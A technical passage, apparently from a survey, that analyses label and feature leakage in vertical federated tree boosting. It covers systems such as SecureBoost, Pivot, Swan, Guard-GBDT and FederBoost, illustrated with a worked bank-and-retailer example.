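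The retailer still has to work out which group contains the defaulters. It gets a clue when the bank next asks for help with {1, 2, 4, 7} but not {3, 5, 6, 8}. The bank may have left out the second group because everyone in it has the same label, which is probably "no default" since most borrowers repay. If the retailer then guesses that everyone in the first group defaulted, it is right about seven of the eight customers, compared with five if it had guessed that nobody defaulted.

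### What the leaf weights would add

The retailer would not need such clues if it could see the leaf weights. Cheng and colleagues prove this for the first tree. In a leaf of n people, let θ be the share who defaulted. Each defaulter has a gradient of a − 1 and each non-defaulter a gradient of a, so

G = nθ(a − 1) + n(1 − θ)a = n(a − θ)

H = na(1 − a)

Without λ, the leaf weight is w = −G/H = (θ − a) / [a(1 − a)]. Solving for θ gives

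θ = a − a(a − 1)w

With a = 0.5, the formula is 0.5 + 0.25w. If the example tree stopped after the root split, its two leaves would have weights of −2 and 1, and the formula would correctly give default rates of 0 and 0.75.

Ignoring λ causes a noticeable error only in small leaves. With λ = 1, the right-hand leaf would have a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, and the formula would give 0.625. In a leaf of 1,000 people with the same mix of labels, the error would be about 0.001.

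Leaf purity is the larger of θ and 1 − θ, so the two leaves have purities of 1 and 0.75. Cheng and colleagues keep the leaf weights with the active party to hide these purities. This is harder when several parties hold labels. *PIVODL* (2021), which is built for that case, must send out leaf values so the parties can update their predictions, and some parties are likely to receive predicted labels that belong to others.

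### Building the first tree alone

Even when the weights are hidden, passive parties can see which sample IDs are grouped together in each node, so Cheng and colleagues suggest that the active party build the first tree alone. They call this version Reduced-Leakage SecureBoost. The passive parties join at the second tree, when the gradients measure only the errors that the first tree left.

The tests used two public credit datasets, one with 150,000 people and the other with 30,000. Mean purity here is the average purity of the leaves, weighted by the number of people in each.

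| | 150,000 people | 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean leaf purity, first tree | 0.806 | 0.716 |
| Mean leaf purity, second tree | 0.667 | 0.638 |
| Accuracy of the full model, SecureBoost | 93.45% | 81.80% |
| Accuracy of the full model, Reduced-Leakage | 93.31% | 81.79% |

The change costs almost no accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that a purity just over 0.6 is low enough to be safe.

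The purity figures are too low to fit their own definition. In the smaller dataset, SecureBoost's first tree correctly classified 78% of the test customers, none of them defaulters, so at least 78% must have been non-defaulters. If the training data had a similar mix, mean purity could not fall below about 0.78, however the tree grouped people. The same problem affects the larger dataset, where about 93% did not default. Cheng and colleagues may have balanced the classes before measuring purity, but they don't say so.

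### Does a purer first tree protect the later ones?

Cheng and colleagues also offer a proof that the purer the first tree is, the less the later trees reveal. As approximations, they replace each person's gradient with the average for that person's class, drop the denominator from the split criterion, and assume that the classes are equally common and that a is 0.5. They then argue that a purer first tree widens the gap between the two classes' average gradient sizes, which makes the next tree more likely to mix the classes.

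Neither step holds in general. For example, two leaves of 100 people, one with 90 defaulters and the other with 10, have a purity of 0.9, but after the update the average gradient has the same size, 0.23, in both classes. This case is missing from the proof because the proof adds up the absolute values of the differences in each leaf, although the differences can cancel out. Even if there is a gap, the simplified criterion is still highest for leaves that contain only one class.

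The eight customers are a counterexample to the conclusion. Suppose the bank's first tree classifies all of them correctly, giving its leaves a purity of 1. The defaulters then have gradients of −0.12 and the others 0.12. These are the original −0.5 and 0.5 scaled down, so every possible cut keeps its rank. The best cut in the second tree is the retailer's "spend at most 600", with a gain of 0.30 instead of 2.25, and the retailer gets the same two groups as before. A γ above 0.30 would block this split.

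The same thing happens with a poor first tree. If the bank makes only its best split in that tree, "income at most 20", the retailer's cut has the highest gain in the second tree, at 1.87.

In real data, a later tree usually has other errors to correct, so it is less likely to repeat an earlier grouping. The local tree mainly removes patterns that the bank could find by itself. But the bank presumably invited the retailer because spending provides information that income doesn't, and that information will still show up in the retailer's splits.

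### ID2Graph

Cheng and colleagues measured purity but did not try to recover labels. Takahashi and colleagues tried to recover them with an attack called ID2Graph. The attacker is an honest-but-curious passive party that knows its own features, the ID sets it can see and the number of classes, but no labels.

The attacker first builds a graph in which each person is a point. It connects two people whenever they share a leaf or, if other parties have made further splits that it can't see, the smallest group it can see. Each shared group adds 1 to the strength of the connection in the first tree, 0.6 in the second, 0.36 in the third and so on, because later boosted trees carry less information about the labels. In a random forest, every tree counts equally because the trees are independent.

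Suppose the retailer owns the root splits of the first two trees, at 600 and 300 respectively. The second split separates customers 3, 5 and 8 from everyone else. Customers 3 and 5 are on the same side of both splits, so their connection has a strength of 1.6. Customer 6 has connections of strength 1 with customers 3, 5 and 8, and of strength 0.6 with customers 1, 2, 4 and 7.

The attacker then looks for communities, which are groups whose members are more strongly connected to each other than expected from their total connections. Takahashi and colleagues use the Louvain method, which starts with each person alone and moves people between groups as long as this improves the result. Here it would put customer 6 with 3, 5 and 8, which restores the grouping from the first tree.

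Finally, the attacker adds community membership to its own table as extra columns, with three times the weight of an ordinary feature. It then runs K-means, a standard clustering method, to divide everyone into as many clusters as there are classes. Large datasets have too many pairs to process in full (60,000 people form 1.8 billion), so for the four largest, Takahashi and colleagues connected people only within blocks of 1,000 and added a few links between blocks.

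Their nine datasets had 569 to 165,632 samples and 2 to 12 classes, and they usually picked the passive party's half of the features at random. The models had five trees with a maximum depth of six.

The scores are V-measures, which run from 0 to 1. A high score means each cluster contains mostly one class and each class is mostly in one cluster. For comparison, the retailer's grouping of the eight customers, which has one person in the wrong group, scores 0.56.

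| Dataset | Own features only | ID2Graph on XGBoost | ID2Graph on random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Parkinson's | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Obesity | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phishing | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Avila (manuscripts) | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Drive diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fashion images | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Fars | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Pucrio (body posture) | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

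The attack beat clustering on the attacker's own features in every case, though the advantage was small for the images. It also beat a simpler attack based on a suggestion by Cheng and colleagues, which assumes that two people have the same label if they ever share a node. On several datasets, the simpler attack put everyone in one cluster and scored 0.

Deeper trees generally leaked more because their leaves were purer. But beyond a certain depth, the leaves contained too few people to give the attacker enough connections. Adding trees helped the attacker against random forests, but not always against XGBoost.

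These scores do not measure how many individual labels an attacker could recover, because ID2Graph produces clusters without assigning labels to them. To assign the labels, the retailer would still need to know a few of them or the approximate default rate.

### The instance clustering attack

*SecureBoost Hyperparameter Tuning via Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (Ren, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes an instance clustering attack. The attack measures the similarity of two people as the share of trees in which they end up in the same leaf, then groups people into clusters by similarity. The attacker is assumed to know one person's label in each cluster, as a retailer might know that one of its customers had gone bankrupt, and gives that label to the whole cluster.

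The later version, *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (Kang, Ren and colleagues, 2024), reports that the attack recovered up to 84% of the labels. The test used a synthetic dataset of 2,000 samples with two classes, and 20 trees of depth seven. Accuracy was measured on equal numbers from each class, so guessing would have been right half the time. The paper does not compare the result with what the passive party could infer from its own features, so it is hard to tell how much the ID sets contributed. Ren and colleagues found lower leakage on tasks with more classes.

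Kang and colleagues also trained ten models of 50 trees each and measured how much the groups in each tree revealed about the labels. The amount fell sharply over the first few trees and then fluctuated. This supports Cheng and colleagues' view that the early trees reveal the most, which their own proof does not support.

It also suggests that one local tree may be too few. With FATE's learning rate of 0.3, the first tree applies only 30% of the correction computed in its leaves, so most of the original pattern remains in the second tree. Kang and colleagues tested the default settings of FATE and of VF²Boost, another vertical boosting system, each with one local tree. Overall, these settings protected labels less well than any others they compared.

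With ten local trees, leakage on the synthetic dataset fell by 25.1% and model performance fell by 1.6%. If the attack originally recovered 84% of the labels, it would now recover about 59% if the reduction is in percentage points, or about 63% if it is relative. The option has been available in FATE since version 1.11.2.

### Limits on purity

Encrypting the ID sets would address the leak directly, but Kang and colleagues consider this too slow for most real projects, and Qian and colleagues also warn of the overhead. Other defences leave the sets readable but are designed to make them less informative.

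One defense is a purity threshold, which Kang and colleagues tested alongside local trees. When a node's purity exceeds the threshold, the active party alone builds everything below that node. Lower thresholds reduced leakage but made the model less accurate.

The rule checks the node being split, not the groups the split creates. In the example, the root has a purity of 5/8, or 0.625, so with a threshold of 0.7 the retailer could still make the root split and would learn about two groups with purities of 1 and 0.75.

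A fixed threshold also works poorly when one class is rare. In the 30,000-person credit dataset, which Kang and colleagues also used, any threshold below about 0.78 would exclude the passive parties from the start, even though the full list of customers doesn't reveal who defaulted.

Takahashi and colleagues avoid both problems with ID-LMID, which compares the classes in each new group with those in the whole dataset. If q is a class's share of the group and p its share of the dataset, the difference is

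D = Σ q ln(q/p)

where the sum runs over all classes. They calculate D for the people in the group and for everyone outside it, and require the larger value to be at most a limit ξ. This also caps the mutual information between the labels and membership of the group, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

For the retailer's root split, D is ln(1/0.625) = 0.47 for the left-hand group and 0.29 for the right-hand group. A limit of 0.5 would allow the split, and a limit of 0.1 would block it.

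If a passive party proposes a cut that would create a group over the limit, the bank rejects it. The bank can still make such a cut itself, but it then builds all the branches below that cut on its own and does not send out the lists.

Takahashi and colleagues tested limits from 0.1 to 2, which are looser than they may appear. With two equally common classes and a split into equal halves, a limit of 0.5 still allows groups that are 95% pure, and a limit of 0.1 allows 72%. The limit also applies to each group separately, so an attacker who combines many groups, as in ID2Graph, can learn more than ξ. Still, Takahashi and colleagues found that ID-LMID balanced accuracy and label protection better than the other defences in most of their tests.

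For boosted trees, ID-LMID also gives the bank more information about the retailer's features. To check ID-LMID's limit, the bank needs the class shares on both sides of every split the retailer could make. The retailer calculates these shares from encrypted labels, and the bank decrypts them. The bank can then combine them with the gradient sums it already uses to infer who is in each bin.

### Noisy labels

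The bank could instead train on labels that it has partly randomised. Label differential privacy limits how much any one label can affect what the other parties see. If two datasets differ in one person's label, no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. With two classes, the simplest method is to keep each label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise flip it. About 88% of labels stay correct at ε = 2, and about 62% at ε = 0.5.

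This guarantee covers everything the passive parties can work out from the lists, including by combining trees, but it doesn't stop them from learning general patterns. If low spenders rarely default, the retailer may still discover this from noisy labels and apply it to individual customers.

The noise does the most damage deep in a tree, where a few wrong labels can change the majority in a leaf. Takahashi and colleagues' Grafting-LDP repairs this damage after training. The bank finds leaves where the noisy and true labels have different majorities, and moves up from each to the first node where they agree. It removes everything below that node and grows a replacement from its own features and the true labels. The passive parties never see the repair, so the privacy guarantee still holds. At prediction time, the bank sends its requests according to the original tree.

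Grafting made the random forests considerably more accurate than noisy labels alone did, with the same level of protection. But it does not work for boosted trees such as SecureBoost's, because repairing one tree would require retraining all the later ones.

Takahashi and colleagues also measured how many encrypted numbers the parties had to exchange, compared with training without a defence:

| Defence | Random forest | XGBoost |
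|---|---|---|
| ID-LMID, ξ = 0.5 | 0.36 times | 0.68 times |
| ID-LMID, ξ = 2 | 0.82 times | 1.17 times |
| Noisy labels, ε = 0.5 | 1.16 times | 1.18 times |
| Noisy labels, ε = 2 | 1.14 times | 1.17 times |
| First tree built alone | not tested | 0.80 times |

Strict limits reduce communication because the bank builds more of the model alone. Noisy labels increase it because they are harder to fit and so make the trees larger. Grafting adds no communication beyond what the noisy labels add.

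### Recent work

Most research on label leaks concerns neural networks. *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning*, a 2024 survey by Liu, Lou and colleagues, lists only ID2Graph under tree models. Most newer attacks and defences also concern neural networks. *LEA* (2026) describes an attack that needs no labelled examples, and *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) examines why such attacks succeed. Among the defences, *VMask* (2025) masks layers of the network and lets the label holder set a limit on leakage, while *LADSG* (2025) substitutes gradients and anonymises labels. These methods deal with the outputs and gradients that parties exchange when they train a neural network, not with lists of the sample IDs in each node.

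For trees, the gradient noise that Zhang and colleagues use also protects labels. In their strictest setting, an attacker trying to infer labels was right 51% of the time. But their privacy guarantee for labels covers only the noisy gradients, not the set of people at each new node, which the parties still share.

The bank also sends the retailer the exact sum of the gradients at each node, without noise. In the first tree, this sum is n(a − θ), where n is the number of people at the node, a is their average starting prediction, and θ is the fraction who defaulted. At the node {1, 2, 4, 7}, the retailer would receive a sum of −1. If it knew that a was 0.5, it could calculate that 0.5 + 1/4, or 75%, of the four people had defaulted.

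## Which leaks disappear when node membership stays encrypted?

Most of the inferences described so far rely on a readable list of the customers at a node, or on a sum that the bank can decrypt. Pivot, a system built by Wu and colleagues, removes both from training. The companies still know which customers they share, but none of them receives a readable list of those at a node.

### Pivot's five-sample example

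The income, age and deposit companies from the earlier Pivot example have five customers in common and are about to split a node that contains customers 1, 2, 3 and 5. In SecureBoost, the parties would exchange that list. In Pivot, each company has five ciphertexts that encrypt 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and no company can tell which ciphertext encrypts the 0.

As in Pivot's prediction protocol, the companies can decrypt something only if all of them take part.

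The label holder knows that customers 1, 3 and 4 are in class 1. It multiplies the ciphertexts of these customers by 1 and the others by 0, which gives an encrypted list of the class 1 customers at the node. It does the same for class 2 and sends both lists to the other companies. The deposit company can now evaluate a cut at 15,000:

| Customer | At the node (encrypted) | Class 1 at the node (encrypted) | Class 2 at the node (encrypted) | Deposit at most 15,000 (known to its owner) |
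|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The deposit company adds up the ciphertexts in each encrypted column for each side of the cut. The hidden totals on each side are two customers, one from each class. Customer 4 has a small deposit but adds nothing to the count, and the deposit company doesn't know this.

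The companies then turn each encrypted count into secret shares. Every company encrypts a random number, and the label holder adds these to the encrypted count. If the count is 1 and the random numbers are 40 from the label holder and 17 and 25 from the others, the companies jointly decrypt the total, 83. The label holder keeps 83 − 40 = 43 as its share, and the others keep −17 and −25. The three shares add up to 1, but no company knows all of them. Real shares come from a very large range and wrap around at its end, so they look random.

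Pivot scores a cut by how much it reduces Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. The node has two customers from each class, so its impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Both sides of the deposit cut also have an impurity of 0.5, so the gain is 0. A cut that put customers 1 and 3 on one side and 2 and 5 on the other would gain 0.5.

The companies calculate these gains on shares. Adding two shared numbers is easy because each company just adds its own shares. To multiply a by b, they use shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product, all prepared in advance. They reveal only d = a − u and e = b − v, which look random, and then use

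ab = de + dv + eu + uv

Every term on the right is either public or something they can calculate on shares. Division and comparison take many such steps.

To find the best cut, the companies keep the highest gain so far in shares. A secure comparison produces a shared s, which is 1 if the new gain is higher and 0 otherwise. They then update

best = best × (1 − s) + new × s

and update the winning cut's owner, feature and number in the same way. After the last candidate, they reveal the winner's identity but not its gain. The owner multiplies the node's encrypted list by its own left and right columns to get the lists for the two new nodes. If the deposit cut won, the left-hand list would encrypt 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. As in encrypted prediction, the owner has to add fresh randomness so that nobody can recognise the entries it multiplied by 0.

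With this protocol, the bank from the running example would never receive the list {3, 5, 6, 8} or a readable total for any of the retailer's bins. The telecom company would not learn that {1, 2, 4, 7} had reached the next node.

Boosting can also reveal which leaf each sample reached. In SecureBoost, the label holder needs this information to recalculate the gradients after each tree. Pivot keeps the predictions and the later trees' targets encrypted, even from the label holder. For classification, it builds a separate tree for each class in every round and converts the scores to probabilities under secret sharing, which makes training much slower.

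### What the agreed output still implies

Wu and colleagues prove that if up to m − 1 of m honest-but-curious companies collude, they learn nothing beyond their own data and the output that everyone agreed to release. They do this by showing that the colluders could have simulated every message they saw using only that data and output. Decryption needs every company, so a single company outside the collusion is enough to protect its own data.

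The guarantee does not cover what the output implies. In Pivot's basic version, the output is the complete tree, including the thresholds that SecureBoost keeps private. Pivot would grow the same tree as before for the bank and the retailer, because Gini impurity ranks the cuts in the same order as the first boosted tree does. The bank would see "monthly spend at most 600" at the root and could compare the tree with its own data:

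- Customers 1, 2 and 4 defaulted, and the only leaf that predicts default is for people who spend more than 600.
- Customers 3, 5 and 6 have incomes of at most 60 and did not default, so the only leaf that fits them is for people who spend at most 600.
- Customers 7 and 8 have incomes above 60 and did not default, so they fit leaves on both sides.

The bank would place six of the eight customers on the correct side of a known threshold without seeing a list of which customers reached each node. It could not be certain of these placements, because the tree shows only the most common class in each leaf. Under SecureBoost, it would know the side for all eight customers but not the threshold of 600.

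### Hiding the thresholds as well

In the enhanced version of Pivot, the companies publish only the feature used at each node. They hide each node's threshold and each leaf's class from everyone, including the split owner.

Suppose the retailer's spending feature wins at the root. The companies reveal this but keep the number of the winning cut in shares. They convert it into an encrypted list with a 1 for the winning cut and a 0 for the others. With three possible cuts and the second as the winner, the list encrypts 0, 1 and 0. The retailer knows which customers would go left at each cut:

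| Customer | First cut | Second cut | Third cut | Hidden result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | left (1) | left (1) | left (1) | 1 |
| 6 | right (0) | left (1) | left (1) | 1 |
| 4 | right (0) | right (0) | left (1) | 0 |

The retailer multiplies each row by the encrypted list and adds up the results. This selects the second column without the retailer learning which column it was.

The retailer then has to combine this encrypted column with the encrypted list of customers at the node, but Paillier encryption cannot multiply two encrypted numbers. The companies therefore convert one of the two numbers into shares. Each company multiplies the other encrypted number by its own share, and the retailer adds up the results. The companies need a joint decryption for every customer in the training data at every split.

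Wu and colleagues designed this version to counter the two leaks, described earlier, that come from publishing the tree. It stops the age and deposit companies from inferring labels because they no longer know where their own features split the customers or what class a leaf predicts. They also have no labels from which to work these out.

It only weakens the other leak, in which the income and age companies collude against the deposit company. Wu and colleagues argue that without the thresholds, colluders cannot work out how the customers are split. But the published tree shows that the root splits on age, and every customer starts at the root, so the two companies can use the income company's labels to score every possible age threshold. The highest-scoring one is the hidden threshold. They can do the same for the income split below it and learn exactly which customers reached the deposit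 test.

The colluding companies still don't know the deposit threshold or the leaf classes. But the tree splits on deposit at that node because deposit separates the classes better than the other features do. The companies can therefore guess that most people in class 1 are on one side and most people in class 2 are on the other, though they can't tell which side has the larger deposits. This does not contradict the security proof, because the inference follows from the published features and the colluders' own data.

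The companies could also hide which feature a split uses, or even which company owns it, by selecting from a longer list of candidate splits. If they hid the owner, the colluders could not be sure that the root split used age. Wu and colleagues warn that this would make the system much slower and the model much harder to interpret.

### Running times

Wu and colleagues compared Pivot with a generic method that puts all the data into secret shares before training. In their largest test, three companies trained one tree of depth four on 200,000 synthetic samples over a local network:

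| Method | Training time | Speed-up over the generic method |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | under 1 minute | not reported |
| Basic Pivot | 35 minutes | 37.5 times |
| Enhanced Pivot | about 12 hours | 1.8 times |
| Generic secret sharing | about 22 hours, calculated from the speed-ups | 1 |

The reported speed-up of up to 4.5 times for the enhanced version comes from tests with more than two companies. The generic method slows down quickly as companies join, because nearly every step requires all of them to communicate. With two companies, as in the bank's case, the enhanced version was about as slow as the generic method.

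Joint decryptions account for most of the difference between the two versions. With 45 features, eight cuts per feature and four classes, the basic version needs about 3,600 decryptions per split, or 54,000 for a full tree with 15 splits, regardless of the number of customers. The enhanced version adds another 200,000 per split, or three million for the full tree. Running the decryptions on six processor cores made the enhanced version train up to 2.7 times faster.

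These times exclude preparing the random numbers used to multiply shares. Encryption reduced accuracy very little. On credit-card data, a single tree was right 82.15% of the time with or without encryption, and the accuracy of boosted trees fell from 82.7% to 82.5%.

### Later systems

Most later systems are for two companies and let the split owner see its own threshold, which avoids the slowest part of enhanced Pivot. *Large-Scale Secure XGB for Vertical Federated Learning* (CIKM 2021) combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption in a system that later papers call HEP-XGB. Squirrel (USENIX Security 2023) uses a lattice-based encryption scheme that packs many numbers into one ciphertext.

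*Private Learning for Vertical Decision Trees* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes Swan, which trains single trees with secret sharing. *Guard-GBDT* compares its own system for boosted trees with HEP-XGB, Squirrel and others. It lists tree shape as the only leak in Pivot, HEP-XGB, Squirrel and Guard-GBDT itself.

| System | Node ID sets | Split owner | Threshold | Tree shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
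| SecureBoost | Readable | Known to the bank | Known to the split owner | Visible |
| Basic Pivot | Hidden | Public | Public | Visible |
| Enhanced Pivot | Hidden | Public | Hidden from everyone | Visible |
| HEP-XGB | Hidden | Inferable if owners see their splits | Hidden from the other company | Visible |
| Squirrel | Hidden | Inferable if owners see their splits | Hidden from the other company | Visible |
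| Swan | Hidden | Known to both companies | Known to the split owner | Visible |
| Guard-GBDT | Hidden | Inferable by both companies | Known to the split owner | Visible |

The comparison in *Guard-GBDT* understates what Pivot leaks, because Pivot's basic version also publishes every threshold and leaf class. The comparison also omits which company owns each split. When there are only two companies, a company that sees its own splits knows that the rest belong to the other.

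In SecureBoost, when the bank stopped splitting the node that held customers 3, 5, 6 and 8, the retailer could guess that they all had the same label. Swan and Guard-GBDT assume complete trees, in which every branch has the same depth, so the retailer can't make this guess from a tree's shape.

A company that sees its own thresholds can still work out some ID sets. Every customer starts at the root, so if the retailer owns the root split at 600, it knows that customers 3, 5, 6 and 8 went left. If it also owns the root split at 300 in the next tree, it has both groupings from the earlier ID2Graph example. Guard-GBDT would not prevent this, though it would stop the retailer from adding groups created by the bank's splits. Enhanced Pivot would prevent it, as would Xie and colleagues' proposed rule that only the label holder splits the root.

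Swan's training algorithm also reveals more cuts than it needs to. At each node, it opens the best cut for every feature to that feature's owner before the companies find the overall winner. If the retailer has ten features, it learns ten cuts that depend on the bank's labels, even if the bank wins the split. The companies could easily avoid this by keeping the cuts in shares and opening only the winner.

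### The cost of the newer designs

Song and colleagues tested Swan against Pivot on datasets of 150 to 30,000 samples. Swan trained 37 to 59 times faster than Pivot on a local network and 109 to 188 times faster between distant servers. The gap is larger over long distances because the companies spend much of their time waiting for messages. One secure division in Pivot takes 32 rounds of communication, which adds up to 2.3 seconds of waiting at the test's delay of 72 milliseconds. Swan's secure comparison takes two rounds. These speed-ups cover only the online phase, after the companies have prepared their random numbers.

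*Guard-GBDT* reduces the amount of data the parties send. Systems that share gradients as 64-bit numbers usually hide all 64 bits, but a gradient between −1 and 1 needs only 18 at the usual precision, so Guard-GBDT hides and sends only those 18. It also uses lookup tables in place of division and the function that converts scores to probabilities.

On a local network, Guard-GBDT was up to 12.21 times faster than one earlier system and up to 2.71 times faster than another. In the paper's abstract, the larger speedup is over SiGBDT, a 2024 system, but in the introduction it is over HEP-XGB. The introduction's version is more plausible because HEP-XGB is older and uses slower encryption.

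The shortcuts may affect which splits the model uses. Guard-GBDT's gain formula, which avoids division, is not equivalent to the usual one as printed, although it is described as equivalent in the paper. At the root of the eight-customer example, without regularisation, it gives the retailer's three cuts scores of 1.5, −5 and −3.5, so it selects the first cut, whereas the usual formula selects the second. Even so, the reported accuracy was within 1 to 2% of ordinary XGBoost's.

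Guard-GBDT also relies on a trusted third party to supply random numbers before training. If this party colluded with the bank, it could give the bank the numbers that hide the retailer's data. In Swan, the two companies prepare the random numbers themselves.

### Tagged gradients and hidden membership

In the reverse sum attack, the bank reads hidden tags from the retailer's bin totals. Weng and colleagues doubt in *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* that secret-sharing the list of people at each node would stop this attack.

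They are right if the bank still decrypts the totals. In the earlier example, the retailer's lower bin at the right-hand node contained customers 4 and 7, and their tags added up to 0.0011. Hiding the node's membership from both companies would not change this total, because it would still include the tags of exactly those customers who were both at the node and in the bin. The bank could identify these customers from the total, and by combining all the bins it could recover the hidden membership list as well. The same would apply to the NVIDIA system that Xu and colleagues describe if its developers hid the ID sets but let the active party keep decrypting the totals.

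The attack fails if the totals stay split into shares, because the bank then has only a random-looking share of each total and cannot read the tags. So the objection does not apply to a system such as Guard-GBDT when the companies follow its protocol after the bank has entered its tagged numbers.

A bank that breaks the protocol further could still defeat basic Pivot. Wu and colleagues point out that the company that adds the random numbers to an encrypted count could add only its own. After the joint decryption, it would subtract that number and read the count. A bank could combine this with tags to find out who was in each bin.

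Even if the bank included all the random numbers, it might still be able to read its tags. Pivot draws the random numbers from the range used for secret sharing. If a Paillier ciphertext can hold much larger numbers, the bank could encrypt an enormous number for each customer instead of a 0 or 1. The random numbers would then hide only the lower digits of the total, and the bank could read the tags in the higher digits. The retailer might notice that the total was too large, but by then the bank would have seen it.

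Wu and colleagues propose an extension to guard against parties that break the protocol. Every company calculates the masked total itself, so nobody can leave out a random number. The companies also commit to their data before training and prove each step, much as in the prediction protocol. As described, these proofs show that the bank knows the numbers it committed to, but they don't show that each one is a 0 or 1. The companies would need to check this separately to rule out enormous numbers. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much the extension would slow Pivot down. Song and colleagues leave protection against deviating companies to future work.

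### What the winning split reveals on its own

If the companies close these gaps and reveal only the winning split, the bank can still enter false labels and features, because even a protocol that enforces every step has to accept whatever data each company provides.

For example, the bank could claim that only customers 5 and 8 defaulted, and add a made-up feature with a cut that puts customers 5, 8 and 1 on one side. This cut has a gain of 0.21. Only a cut that separates exactly customers 5 and 8 from everyone else can beat it, with a gain of 0.375. So if the retailer wins the split, the bank knows that customers 5 and 8 are together at one end of one of the retailer's features. The retailer does win here, because customers 5 and 8 are its two lowest spenders.

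The bank can learn this even in Swan or Guard-GBDT, where it sees only that the retailer owns the split. In basic Pivot, it would also see the split's feature and threshold. With thousands of customers, the bank would rarely guess a complete group correctly, so it would have to ask less specific questions.

Learning from the winning cuts is much slower than reading tagged totals. With 1,000 candidate cuts, the identity of the winner reveals at most about ten bits, so the seven splits in a tree of depth three reveal at most about 70. Recording one customer's exact bins on ten features with 32 bins each takes 50 bits. A bank that could read tagged totals used one tree to place 1,860 customers on ten features.

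The bank could repeat the trick over many trees and training runs. Having to commit to its labels before training would stop it from changing them between trees, but it could still commit to false ones. The retailer can limit what the bank learns by agreeing in advance on the number of trees and refusing to retrain without a good reason.

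## How well do noise and coarser bins protect feature order?

Encrypting node membership can increase training time from a minute to hours. Feature-gathering designs are faster. The retailer deliberately puts some customers in the wrong bin, then sends the bank its bins with the IDs in each. The bank then trains the whole model by itself on unencrypted data.

The bank keeps the labels and gradients, and the retailer learns only which of its own cuts the bank used. But without the noise, the retailer would reveal the complete bin order, which the reverse sum attack is designed to recover.

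### What ε limits

Label differential privacy limits the influence of one person's label. The original form of differential privacy, designed for publishing statistics, applies the same e^ε limit to a person's whole record, which limits how well an observer can tell whether that person took part. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *FederBoost* that hiding participation is the wrong aim here, because the parties already know which customers they share. The retailer wants to hide the feature values it holds for those customers.

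They therefore use the local form, in which the retailer randomises each value before sending it. For any two possible values v and v′ and any output y, the randomising method M must satisfy

Pr[M(v) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(v′) = y]

The message can change the bank's odds of one value over another by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever those odds were beforehand. This factor is 2.7 for ε = 1 and 55 for ε = 4.

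At ε = 4, one reported answer can change the bank's odds by a factor of up to about 55, but the noise can still protect a rare fact. Suppose 12 of 10,000 customers buy glucose test strips, and the retailer flips each yes or no with probability 1.8%, the rate that ε = 4 allows. The retailer will report about 191 buyers, of whom about 12 are real. For a customer reported as a buyer, the bank's estimate of the chance that this is true rises from 0.12% to about 6%. For a fact that is true of half the customers, the same noise would leave the bank 98% sure.

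### FederBoost

In FederBoost, the retailer sorts each column and divides it into q bins. It then draws a random bin for each customer:

- The customer stays in the true bin with probability e^ε / (e^ε + q − 1).
- The customer moves to any particular other bin with probability 1 / (e^ε + q − 1).

The ratio of the first probability to the second is e^ε, which is the guarantee. The retailer sends the noisy bins once, and the bank uses them for every tree. The bank also divides the training customers according to these bins, so it doesn't receive the true list of customers who go left when it chooses a split.

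With the retailer's four bins and ε = 2.2, e^ε is about 9, so each customer stays in the correct bin with probability 9/12, or 75%, and moves to each of the other three bins with probability 1/12. If the bank sees customer 6 in the second bin and knows nothing else about the customer's spending, it can be 75% sure that customer 6 belongs there, compared with 25% before the message.

On average, two of the eight customers will move to another bin. If customer 1 lands in the lowest bin and customer 3 in the highest, the gain of the best cut on spending falls from 2.25 to 0.25. The bank's own split, "income at most 20", has a gain of 0.89, so the bank would no longer use the retailer's feature at the root. With thousands of customers, such errors partly average out.

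The table shows how often the bank would be right about one customer's bin at other settings, if the bins are equally full:

| | 4 bins | 16 bins | 32 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| ε = 1 | 48% | 15% | 8% |
| ε = 2 | 71% | 33% | 19% |
| ε = 4 | 95% | 78% | 64% |

Tian and colleagues tested ε = 4 with 16 bins. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

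| Dataset | XGBoost on pooled data | FederBoost without noise | FederBoost, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, 150,000 people | 86.10% | 85.85% | 85.70% |
| Credit, 30,000 people | 78.04% | 77.65% | 77.27% |
| Particle physics, 290,000 samples | 87.37% | 87.10% | 86.69% |

The noise reduces model performance by at most 0.4 points, but it doesn't hide much of the customers' order. About 85% of pairs of customers who belong in different bins still appear in the right order. At ε = 1, about 50% would appear in the right order and 43% in the wrong one, so the bank would learn very little about the order of any particular pair.

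With this method, FederBoost trained 32 trees on 50,000 samples in 32 seconds, compared with about ten hours reported for Pivot on a task of the same size. The method also needs fewer exchanges. In tests by Qian and colleagues, training XGBoost on a credit dataset took about 36 exchanges when the passive party sent its bins and about 120 when the label holder sent out gradients.

### Gaps in the guarantee

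The proof assumes that changing one customer's value changes only that customer's bin. This holds if the retailer fixes the boundaries in advance, but not if it keeps the bins equally full. If customer 8's spending rose from 100 to 950, customers 2, 3 and 4 would also change bins. The noisy bins could then reveal more about customer 8 than ε allows.

Tian and colleagues also treat leaks from the finished model as out of scope. If the retailer answers prediction requests from its true data, the bank can request predictions for the training customers and learn which side of every threshold in the model each customer is on. To prevent this, the retailer would have to answer from the noisy bins it has already sent.

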